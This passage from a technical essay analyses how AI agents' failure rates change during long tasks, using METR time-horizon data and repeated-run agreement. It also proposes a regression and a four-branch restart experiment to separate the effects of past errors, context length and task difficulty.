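Hamilton found a shape below 1 for every model. The leading models had values between 0.6 and 0.9, and humans about 0.37. He concluded that agents become less likely to fail as a task goes on, rather than getting worse as errors accumulate. If so, either self-conditioning is weak or something else outweighs it. Hamilton also warned that the time a task takes humans and its difficulty are closely tied in these data, so a falling curve could reflect either.

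This analysis changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), he wrote that agents probably don't have a constant hazard, because every model's shape parameter was significantly below 1 and most were near 0.6.

The choice of curve matters most at high reliability. For an agent with a 50% horizon of five hours, a constant hazard gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, while a Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives 16 seconds. According to Ord, METR's log-logistic curve gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long as the Weibull curve does. The two curves fit the data about equally well, and each did better for seven of the 14 language models that Hamilton compared. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) estimates that measuring 99% horizons would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of lengths, more than its entire current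 suite contains.

### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

A pooled curve can show a falling hazard even if the hazard is constant in every task. Suppose half the tasks of every length have a hazard of 0.10 per step and the other half 0.01. The success rate for tasks of $t$ steps is then

$$S(t)=\tfrac12(0.90)^t+\tfrac12(0.99)^t.$$

An analyst who treats this as the survival curve of a single process would calculate the following hazards.

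| Steps completed | Share of surviving runs on hard tasks | Pooled hazard at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 20 | 13% | 2.2% |
| 50 | 1% | 1.1% |

The pooled hazard falls because runs on hard tasks drop out early. A Weibull curve through the success rates at 5 and 20 steps would have a shape parameter of 0.77, in the middle of Hamilton's range for leading models. Ord described this effect in a footnote to his 2025 paper, noting that the hazard could be constant for every task even if the pooled hazard is not.

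METR's tasks do seem to differ a great deal. Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fitted a model in which tasks that take people equally long can differ in difficulty for an AI. He estimated Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon, the longest human completion time at which it has an 80% chance of success. This was 21 minutes for a task of average difficulty but only 0.8 minutes for a task picked at random among those of equal length, because the hardest tasks lower the average success rate. The size of this spread is uncertain, since some of it comes from errors in the human times. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model, which treated measured and estimated times separately, gave much longer 80% horizons.

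Errors in the human times also flatten the pooled curve, because they mix tasks of different true lengths. Occasional failures on very easy tasks flatten it too. When METR counted Claude Opus 4.6 as passing every task shorter than 15 minutes, the fitted curve became steeper and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Human results mix people of different ability as well as different tasks, which might explain part of the gap between the human shape parameter of 0.37 and the higher values for agents.

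### What a single-run curve can rule out

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, worked out exactly which patterns within tasks are compatible with a given curve. In Zhao's model, a task of length $t$ has a success probability of

$$p=e^{-Z(t/s)^k}.$$

$Z$ is the task's difficulty, which varies from task to task but has the same distribution at every length. The shape $k$ is the same for all tasks and describes the hazard within a task, which rises if $k$ is above 1 and falls if $k$ is below 1. Hamilton's $\kappa$ describes the pooled curve instead.

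Zhao proves that a pooled Weibull curve with shape $\kappa$ can come from tasks that each have any shape $k$ of at least $\kappa$. A pooled shape of 0.6 is compatible with a falling hazard in every task ($k=0.6$), a constant one ($k=1$) or a rising one ($k=2$), each with a different spread of difficulty. All three produce exactly the same pooled curve, so measuring it more precisely would not distinguish them. Differences between tasks can make a rising hazard look like a falling one, but not the reverse.

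The same holds for METR's log-logistic curve,

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ the steepness. Any $k$ of at least $\beta$ can produce it. A $\beta$ above 1 would therefore show that the hazard rises within tasks, if the model is right. Zhao's estimates exceed 1 for 15 of 32 language models in METR's older data, although Hamilton found a falling hazard for every model with the Weibull curve. Since the two curves fit about equally well, the apparent direction of the hazard depends partly on which one the analyst chooses.

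### Why agreement between runs carries information

Repeated runs of the same task can narrow down $k$, because they show how much the agent's chance of success varies between tasks. An agent might average 50% success on a set of one-hour tasks. Two runs of the same task will have the same outcome half the time if the agent has an even chance on every task, but every time if it always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest.

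Differences between tasks flatten the pooled curve, so the more the tasks differ, the more steeply the chance of success on each task must fall with length to produce the curve we observe. Strong agreement between runs therefore points to a high $k$.

The model makes this exact. If two runs of a task are independent, the chance that both succeed is

$$p^2=e^{-2Z(t/s)^k}=e^{-Z(2^{1/k}t/s)^k}.$$

This is the chance that a single run succeeds on a task of the same difficulty $Z$ that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long. Because difficulty has the same distribution at every length, the relation also holds for averages over tasks:

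$$\Pr(\text{two runs both succeed at length } t)=S(2^{1/k}t).$$

On a log scale of human time, the curve for two successes is the single-run curve shifted by $1/k$ doublings. The table applies this to an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour and a $\beta$ of 0.8, whose single-run curve is the same in every row.

| Hazard within tasks | $1/k$ | Both runs of a one-hour task succeed | Two runs agree | Length at which a single run succeeds as often |
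|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling ($k=0.8$) | 1.25 | 33% | 67% | 143 minutes |
| Constant ($k=1$) | 1 | 36% | 73% | 120 minutes |
| Rising ($k=2$) | 0.5 | 43% | 86% | 85 minutes |

A shift of less than one doubling therefore means a rising hazard, and this does not depend entirely on the Weibull form. Zhao shows that for any shape of hazard, if the average hazard up to time $t$ never rises as $t$ increases, the shift is at least one doubling at every length.

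*Measuring the Unmeasurable* used the gap between the rate of repeated success and the square of the single-run rate to detect hidden differences between tasks. Zhao uses the size of this gap and the shape of the success curve to estimate $k$. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that in METR's data, all of a language model's runs on the same task had the same outcome in 83% of cases. They would have expected about 60% if runs were independent and success depended only on the model and the human time.

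### METR's repeated runs

Zhao applied the method to two public sets of METR data. The older one has 170 tasks and about 41,600 runs, and the newer one has 228 tasks and about 24,000 runs. They share 155 tasks, so the newer set is not an independent replication.

For each task, Zhao calculates the share of pairs of runs in which both succeeded. If six of eight runs succeed, for example, both runs succeed in 15 of the 28 pairs, or 54%. Zhao then estimates how far the curve through these shares lies from the single-run curve.

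Runs that start together may agree for reasons unrelated to the task, such as a server fault that affects them all. This would make $1/k$ too small and make the hazard falsely appear to rise. Zhao therefore repeated the analysis using only pairs of runs from different batches, with batches separated by gaps of at least an hour between start times. The table shows these cross-batch estimates of $1/k$, with 95% intervals, for the frontier models, which Zhao defines as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes.

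| Language model | Older data | Newer data |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.76) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16 to 0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.61) | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | – | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.97) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

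In the older data, the intervals for all five frontier models lie below 1, as they would if the hazard rose during a task. The estimates correspond to values of $k$ between 2.3 and 4.1, which would mean that the hazard rises steeply. With GPT-5's $k$ of 3.3, the hazard at the end of a task would be about five times the hazard halfway through. If GPT-5 completed a task 90% of the time, it would complete an otherwise similar task twice as long 36% of the time, compared with 81% under a constant hazard.

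The result for the older data is fairly robust. When Zhao used all pairs of runs, the intervals for all five models were below 1 in eight of twelve versions of the analysis, including one that left out METR's set of very short tasks. Three of the five intervals stayed below 1 when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. But the models attempted the same tasks, so their results are not independent. Zhao also did not correct for the number of intervals tested.

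In the newer data, the result depends on how METR measured human times. METR timed people on some tasks and had researchers or experts estimate the times for the rest. With both kinds of task and all pairs of runs, nine of ten frontier models have intervals for $1/k$ below 1. With only the timed tasks, none of the ten do, and with only the estimated tasks, none of the six that Zhao could analyse do. This is partly because each subset has fewer tasks, which makes the results less precise. But the point estimates of $1/k$ also change. Across all the language models that Zhao could analyse, the median is 0.66 with both kinds of task, 0.78 with only timed tasks and 0.98 with only estimated ones.

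Random errors in the recorded times could push $1/k$ up by making the shift look larger than it is, which would hide a rising hazard. This could explain why $1/k$ is highest for estimated times. METR found that 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true time, so the errors can be large.

But the combined median is lower than the other two, and errors of this kind would probably put it between them. Another possible cause is that the mix of timed and estimated tasks changes with task length. In its announcement of the newer data, METR (2026) reports that it had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so most long tasks have estimated times. If timed and estimated tasks also differ in difficulty, combining them can change the shift. Zhao names both explanations but could not establish either.

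No version of Zhao's main analysis gives an interval for $1/k$ entirely above 1 in either data set. Repeated runs therefore don't support the falling hazard that Hamilton and Ord inferred, although they don't rule it out for every model.

AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code for the paper, and Zhao reports checking the results personally. The formula for the shift can be verified in a few lines. The data analysis is harder to check, but Zhao has published the code.

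### The assumptions behind the shift

The method assumes that runs of a task are independent given the task's difficulty. Comparing different batches removes the effect of faults that last less than about an hour, but not of faults or other influences that persist across batches. Zhao calculated how strongly runs would have to be correlated, beyond what difficulty explains, for a constant hazard to produce the frontier estimates. The required correlation was between 0.57 and 0.77 in the older data and between 0.26 and 0.65 in the newer data. Runs in the same batch showed no extra correlation in the newer data, where the upper limit of the interval was 0.07. In the older data the interval ran from −0.43 to 0.82, so the check could not rule out a correlation large enough to explain the result.

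Difficulty must also have the same distribution at every task length, apart from the effect of length itself. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but tasks twice as long have twice the hazard per minute. The exponent in the formula for $p$ then grows with $t^2$, and the method gives $k=2$ even though the hazard doesn't rise during any task. Faulty tasks could also make the estimate of $k$ too high. This would happen if scoring errors that reject every correct solution were more common among long tasks, because runs of the affected tasks would all fail. For the newer data, METR removed 15 tasks and updated 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the task was easy to cheat on or the scoring had errors.

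To interpret $k$ as a change in the failure rate during a run, we have to assume that a long task behaves like a short one continued, so that the first half hour of a four-hour task is as risky as a half-hour task of the same difficulty. We can't test this with METR's data because no task appears at two lengths.

Nguyen and Fithian's estimates of how difficult METR's tasks are for AI give some reason to doubt that long tasks are short ones continued. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30, but it rises steadily below and above that range. If long tasks were short ones continued, agents would almost stop failing after the first two human minutes of work and start again after half an hour. A more natural explanation is that METR's two-minute and half-hour tasks require different kinds of work.

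Zhao's estimates also assume that the single-run curve is log-logistic. A version without this assumption gave intervals that all included 1 and were too wide to be informative. Zhao also estimated $k$ from sets of three successful runs. For five of the 20 language models in the newer data, this estimate differed significantly from the one based on pairs, when chance would produce about one such difference. Among the frontier models, this happened for one of ten in the newer data and none of the five in the older data, so Zhao's statistical model seems to describe them better than the other language models.

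### Why a rising hazard would not identify the cause

Even if all these assumptions held and $k$ were clearly above 1, we would not know why the hazard rises. A hazard that grows in proportion to the time worked gives $k=2$, and several processes could produce it:

- The context grows at a steady rate, and each additional page of text raises the chance of failure by the same amount.
- The later parts of every task are harder than the earlier ones.
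- The agent makes small mistakes at a steady rate, and each one left in its context makes a fatal mistake slightly more likely.

Only the last of these is self-conditioning. Small mistakes that damage files instead of misleading the agent would have the same effect on the curve. If the first mistake always ended the task, self-conditioning could not affect the curve, just as it cannot affect data on first errors. A falling hazard would not rule out self-conditioning, because agents might make most of their fatal mistakes early on, while working out what a task requires, and this early risk could outweigh a smaller effect of past errors later on.

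A high $k$ can occur without mistakes accumulating. If an agent solved every task up to a certain difficulty and failed every harder one, two runs of a task would always agree. The method would then give a $1/k$ of zero, the most extreme rise in hazard possible, even though the agent never gets worse during a run. Real agents may partly resemble this one, since many of the failures that Wang and colleagues examined would probably have recurred after a restart. Such failures make repeated runs agree, regardless of what the agents remember of their earlier mistakes.

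## A test that separates past errors, context length and task difficulty

An analyst can get much closer to explaining why errors become more common if she has step-by-step traces and can restart her agent from a saved state. Success curves can't explain it, and ordinary logs rarely can. She first fits a regression to existing logs to see whether past errors predict new ones, then runs an experiment to test whether they cause them. The components come from published work, but this combination, including the equation, the two-by-two experiment and the closing decision table, is a new proposal that nobody seems to have tried on real agents.

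### Preparing the logs

Before counting any transitions, the analyst should write down what starts and ends an error, and this rule has to depend on the error. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026), a study of failed tool calls, distinguishes errors that the agent can fix from errors that it can't. If a tool rejects an empty value, the agent recovers by calling it again with a proper one. If the tool denies permission, the agent should stop calling it and tell the user. An analyst who accepts only a successful call as a recovery would record an agent that did this as stuck.

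She should also score different kinds of error separately. Serval at first gave each line of the model's output a single label, so a higher-ranked error hid any other error on the same line. Once the counter had gone wrong, every later line was labeled a counter error, and mistakes in the sums were not recorded. He rescored all the runs after an outside review.

The test requires several runs of each task with the same model and software, for example 50 tasks with ten runs each. For every step, the analyst records the number of tokens in the context and the number of earlier errors still in it.

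### The regression

Let $Y_{it}$ be 1 if run $i$ is in error at step $t$ and 0 if it is on track. For a run on task $j$, the regression is

$$\ln\frac{p_{i,t+1}}{1-p_{i,t+1}}=\alpha_j+\beta_L L_{it}+\beta_N N_{it}+\beta_E Y_{it}+\beta_D D_{it},$$

where $p_{i,t+1}$ is the chance that the run is in error at the next step. $L$ is the context length, $N$ the number of past errors that the agent has already recovered from, and $D$ the number of steps in the present state. Bogdanov and colleagues used the same kind of regression, but without terms for past errors.

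| Term | What it tests |
|---|---|
| $\alpha_j$ | Whether tasks differ in difficulty |
| $\beta_L$ | Whether errors become more likely as the context grows |
| $\beta_N$ | Whether past errors change the chance of an error |
| $\beta_E$ | Whether an error tends to last more than one step |
| $\beta_D$ | Whether the time spent in the present state matters |

A first-order Markov chain can have a large $\beta_E$, so a large value is not evidence against the Markov property. *Approximate conditional inference for panel logit models allowing for state dependence* explains that, in a model with no other history terms, $\beta_E$ is the log-odds ratio between successive outcomes. For the first-order, two-state chain with a 5% chance of an error after a success and a 40% chance of recovery after an error, $\beta_E$ is 3.35.

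Past errors may affect the chance of a new error, $a$, and the chance of recovery, $r$, differently. The analyst should therefore fit the equation separately to on-track steps and to steps in error, which makes $\beta_E$ unnecessary. If $\beta_N$ is 0.15 in the on-track regression, an agent with a 5% chance of an error when it has no past errors would have a 10% chance after five errors, at the same context length.

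$D$ needs a cap, such as five steps. Without one, $D$ equals the step number for every agent that has not yet erred, and the regression can hardly separate its effect from that of context length. If agents move from easy to hard kinds of work during a run, such as from reading files to editing them, the equation also needs a term for the kind of step.

The test needs the number of past errors, not just the step number. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) considers a model in which each earlier error adds the same amount $c$ to the chance of failure. If all steps are otherwise equally hard, with a failure chance of $\bar q$ when nothing has gone wrong, the average chance at step $t$ is about $\bar q(1+c)^{t-1}$. With $c=0.01$, it doubles in 70 steps. A growing context could produce the same increase, and easier later steps could cancel it out. But runs at the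 same step of the same task often have different numbers of past errors, and $\beta_N$ is estimated from those differences.

### Correlated causes and missing steps

Past errors and context length usually grow together. If their correlation within tasks is 0.9, the variance of the estimate of $\beta_N$ is $1/(1-0.9^2)=5.3$ times what it would be if they were unrelated, so the analyst needs about five times as much data for the same precision. The most informative runs are those in which one changes without the other, for instance because a tool printed a very long file or the software deleted old turns.

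Errors also lengthen the context by adding failed attempts and error messages. The regression compares agents with equally long contexts, so $\beta_N$ excludes any harm that errors do by adding text.

Runs that end early can also bias the estimate. The regression assumes that they would have continued like the remaining runs with the same task, context length and error history. This is reasonable for a run that reaches a fixed step limit. But if agents tend to stop when past errors have affected them most, the late steps come from the runs that past errors harmed least, and $\beta_N$ will probably be too low. The analyst can record why each run ended and repeat the regression on an early part of the task that nearly all runs reach.

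### Why each short run should not have its own intercept

All runs of a task share an intercept, $\alpha_j$, in the equation. Giving each run its own intercept would remove any lasting difference between runs, but in short runs it biases the estimated effect of earlier outcomes downwards, as in Lee's regression on off-path tool calls.

If a run of 60 steps has a single error at step 40, its error rate is 1 in 40 up to and including that step and zero afterwards. Comparing steps only within this run would make a past error appear to prevent new ones.

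Miller and Sanjurjo (2018), in *Surprised by the Hot Hand Fallacy?*, demonstrate a related bias with three flips of a fair coin. Six of the eight possible sequences have a head in the first two flips. For each of these six, we can calculate the share of flips right after a head that are also heads. These shares average 5/12 instead of 1/2. Pooling the flips from all six sequences removes the bias in this example, since four of the eight flips that follow a head are heads.

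*Biases in Dynamic Models with Fixed Effects* (Nickell, 1981) gives formulas for the bias when a linear regression includes the previous outcome and a separate intercept for each individual (here, each run). The bias doesn't disappear as the number of individuals grows if each is observed for a fixed number of periods. When successive outcomes are independent, the bias is $-1/T$ for $T$ pairs of consecutive steps. With ten pairs per run, an error would seem to lower the chance of an error at the next step by ten percentage points. With 200 pairs, the bias is half a percentage point.

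It can be large enough to reverse a result. Dobronyi, Gu and colleagues (2021), in *Identification of Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects*, studied the employment of 5,097 young Americans over three yearly transitions. They estimated how working in one year affects the odds of working in the next, adjusting for the spouse's income.

| Method | Effect on the log odds | Odds multiplied by |
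|---|---|---|
| One intercept for everybody | 3.11 | 22 |
| A separate intercept for each person | −0.68 | 0.5 |
| Dobronyi and colleagues' method | 1.44 | 4.2 |
| Honoré and Weidner's method | 1.89 | 6.6 |

The last two methods allow for lasting differences between people without estimating an intercept for each person. *Moment Conditions for Dynamic Panel Logit Models with Fixed Effects* (2020) describes how to derive such estimates for short series. An analyst with short runs could use such a method to estimate the effect of the last outcome, but would have to adapt it to estimate the effect of the number of past errors.

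A random intercept assumes that the differences between runs follow a known distribution, such as the normal. Allison (2015), in *Don't Put Lagged Dependent Variables in Mixed Models*, warns that combining it with the previous outcome usually leads to severe bias. One reason, in a survey of employment, is that people with a high tendency to work are also more likely to be working when the survey begins. Agent logs that start at step 1 should largely avoid this problem, because every run begins with no past errors. The result still depends on the assumed distribution, and logs that start mid-run have the same problem as the survey.

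The simplest choice is to give all runs of a task the same intercept. With ten runs of 60 steps, each intercept is estimated from 600 steps, so the bias is small. However, this does not remove differences between runs of the same task, such as an early decision that makes one run harder, and these differences can make $\beta_N$ too high.

### Labels that get worse as the run gets longer

Randomly missed errors can make a first-order Markov chain look as if it depends on more than the previous step. This is harder to correct if the share of missed errors changes during a run. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) asked language models to find the critical error in failed runs, and their accuracy fell as the runs got longer. Labels from such a model could therefore hide a real effect of context length, or create a false one if the model marks too many correct steps as wrong.

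The study also shows how much the definition of an error matters. The agents later repaired 205 of the 331 non-critical errors. Another 104 persisted to the end, and 22 were never repaired but did not affect any later decision. The analyst has to decide in advance whether an agent with a harmless, unrepaired error counts as on track.

Where executable checks exist, such as whether a file still compiles, they are a better way to label errors than a model's judgement. Otherwise, people should check the labels on a random sample of early and late steps without knowing how the run ended. The analyst can then simulate a first-order Markov chain, add labelling mistakes at the rates found in the sample, and fit the same regression. If the simulated runs also give a $\beta_N$ of 0.15, labelling mistakes alone could explain her result.

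### Branching one run into four

Even with perfect labels, $\beta_N$ could be positive because of a hard stretch within the task or damage to the environment. An experiment can hold both fixed by saving the environment in the middle of a run, changing only the history that the agent sees, and letting the agent continue. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a claim about the effect of an agent's history needs this kind of evidence.

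To separate past errors from context length, she starts four branches from the same saved state. She leaves the errors in the history of two branches and corrects them in the other two. In each pair, she lengthens one branch's context with irrelevant text. The table gives an invented chance of a new error per step for each branch.

| History | Short context | Padded context | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
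| Errors corrected | 4% | 6% | 5% |
| Errors kept | 8% | 12% | 10% |

The rows differ by five percentage points on average, which estimates the effect of seeing past errors. The columns differ by three points on average, which estimates the effect of added length. Past errors raise the chance of a new error by four points in a short context and six in a padded one, so the interaction is two points. A positive interaction would mean that past errors do more harm in a long context.

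The experimenter should choose the saved states by a fixed rule, such as the first on-track step after the third repaired error. She must also compare the branches with each other, because a restarted agent sometimes does better by chance. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026), a benchmark for diagnosing failed runs, uses a placebo to account for this. To test whether changing one action rescues a run, it takes the success rate of restarts with the changed action and subtracts the success rate of restarts that repeat the agent's original action, using five continuations of each. Here, the branch with a short context and its errors intact is the placebo.

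To measure the chance of recovery, $r$, the experimenter would need a second set of branches that start while the agent is in error. She should leave the current error in place and correct only the older ones, because editing the current error out of the text would make the history contradict the environment.

### What the corrected text must match

A corrected history is usually shorter because it has no error messages or repeated attempts. Without added text to equalize the lengths, the comparison between rows would also include the effect of length.

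If a stronger model writes the corrections, the agent may improve just by imitating their style. To avoid this, the experimenter can return to the point before an error, sample the same agent until it gets the step right, and use that attempt. She should also replace some text in the branches that keep their errors, for example with other failed attempts by the same agent, so that all branches contain edits.

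The corrected text must remain in the agent's own turn. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe a study in which Chen and colleagues moved the same wrong claims between a model's own thoughts and messages from users, tools or memory. Changing the source raised the models' rate of explicit correction by 23 to 93 percentage points.

Most importantly, the history has to agree with the tool results and the environment. If the text shows a successful edit but the file on disk is unchanged, the contradiction may cause new mistakes, which would make past errors seem less harmful than they are. For this reason, Pakhomov and Nijkamp warn against pairing a repaired history with a damaged environment. The safest starting points are those where the agent has completely undone its mistakes.

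Because of this restriction, the experiment measures only the effect of the text. To include damage to the environment, the experimenter has to branch before the error occurs or restore the environment together with the history. The effect of that damage can be large. In ChainSWE, another study that Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe, coding agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when researchers reset the code to a correct version each time, and 36.5% when the agents continued from their own earlier work.

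Serval's results suggest that irrelevant padding before every message can disrupt a model in ways that length doesn't explain, so it is better to add the padding once, early in the history, and to try more than one kind.

### Checking that a restart reproduces the run

A saved environment may omit something that affects what happens next. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this with a fixed program in place of a language model, in an environment whose tools sometimes failed at random. They restored identical snapshots of 24 states. The restored copies agreed with one another for all 24 states, but differed from the original run for 9 states when the tool failure rate was 5% and for 20 when it was 20%. The snapshots did not record how far the program had advanced through its sequence of random numbers, and restoring that position removed the differences.

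Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the problem, so the experimenter has to compare at least one copy with the original run. For a deterministic environment, Canale and Soulis repeat every recorded action and check that every result matches byte for byte. A hosted language model may give different answers to the same prompt, so exact repetition can be impossible. The experimenter then needs several continuations of each branch to compare error rates.

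She should also fix the number of continuations and the reasons for excluding one before seeing any results. *CHILL-Harness* (2026), which uses paired restarts to compare ways of organising an agent's work, requires this for a comparison to be valid.

### How many steps the experiment needs

For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of independent steps needed in each arm is

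$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

Detecting a difference between error rates of 5% and 10% requires $7.84\times0.1375/0.0025$, or about 430, steps per arm. Each arm is one row in the table of invented numbers, so it includes both a short and a padded branch.

Steps from the same run are rarely independent. With $m$ steps per run and a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the required number of steps grows by a factor of $1+(m-1)\rho$. With ten steps per run and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so each arm needs about 820 steps, or 82 continuations.

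| Error rates | Independent steps per arm | With ten steps per run and a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 10% | 430 | 820 |
| 5% and 7.5% | 1,470 | 2,800 |
| 5% and 6% | 8,200 | 15,500 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 | 4,400 |

Longer continuations don't help much. With 30 steps each instead of ten, the first comparison still needs 56 continuations per arm, which doubles the total number of steps. New starting points on different tasks are a better use of the budget. Each starting point supplies all four branches, so comparing branches from the same starting point removes some of the variation between tasks and may take fewer steps than the table shows.

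After the first new error in a corrected branch, its history is no longer error-free. A strict comparison therefore counts steps only up to and including that error. With a limit of ten steps, each continuation then yields an average of 8.0 steps at a 5% error rate and 6.5 at 10%, so the experimenter needs more continuations to reach the same total number of steps.

The same branches provide estimates of the effects of both errors and length. Detecting a five-point interaction between errors and length takes about four times as many steps as detecting an average difference of five points between the rows.

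### Choosing a model after the test

| Result | What to do |
|---|---|
| Tasks are similar and the intervals for all other effects exclude anything large | Pool the counts and use the two-state chain |
| Only the task intercepts differ | Estimate $a$ and $r$ separately for each task or level of difficulty |
| Context length matters | Add the length, in a few bands, to the state |
| Past errors matter in both the logs and the experiment | Add the number of errors still in the context to the state |
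| The chance of recovery changes with time spent in the error, after adjusting for task | Use a semi-Markov model |
| Past errors matter in the logs but have little effect in the experiment | Look for damage to the environment, hard stretches or labelling mistakes |

More than one row can apply, and the analyst may then have to combine the changes.

A non-significant result does not establish the Markov property. Serval had planned to conclude that a reminder had stopped the rise in errors if $p>0.05$. He later called this a bad design, because an experiment with less data meets that criterion more easily. In another comparison, he decided beforehand to treat two error rates as equivalent only if the interval for their ratio lay between 0.8 and 1.25. The estimated ratio was 0.91, but the interval ran from 0.34 to 2.5, so he could conclude neither that the rates differed nor that they were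 equivalent.

The analyst should therefore report an interval for every effect. Suppose both arms of the experiment have 820 steps and an error rate of 5%. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.9 to +2.9 percentage points, so past errors might still raise the rate from 5% to 7.9%. That increase would cut an agent's chance of completing 20 steps without a new error from 36% to 19%. If past errors have no effect, the experiment would need about 10,000 independent steps in each arm to have an 80% chance of producing an interval that lies within one percentage point of zero.
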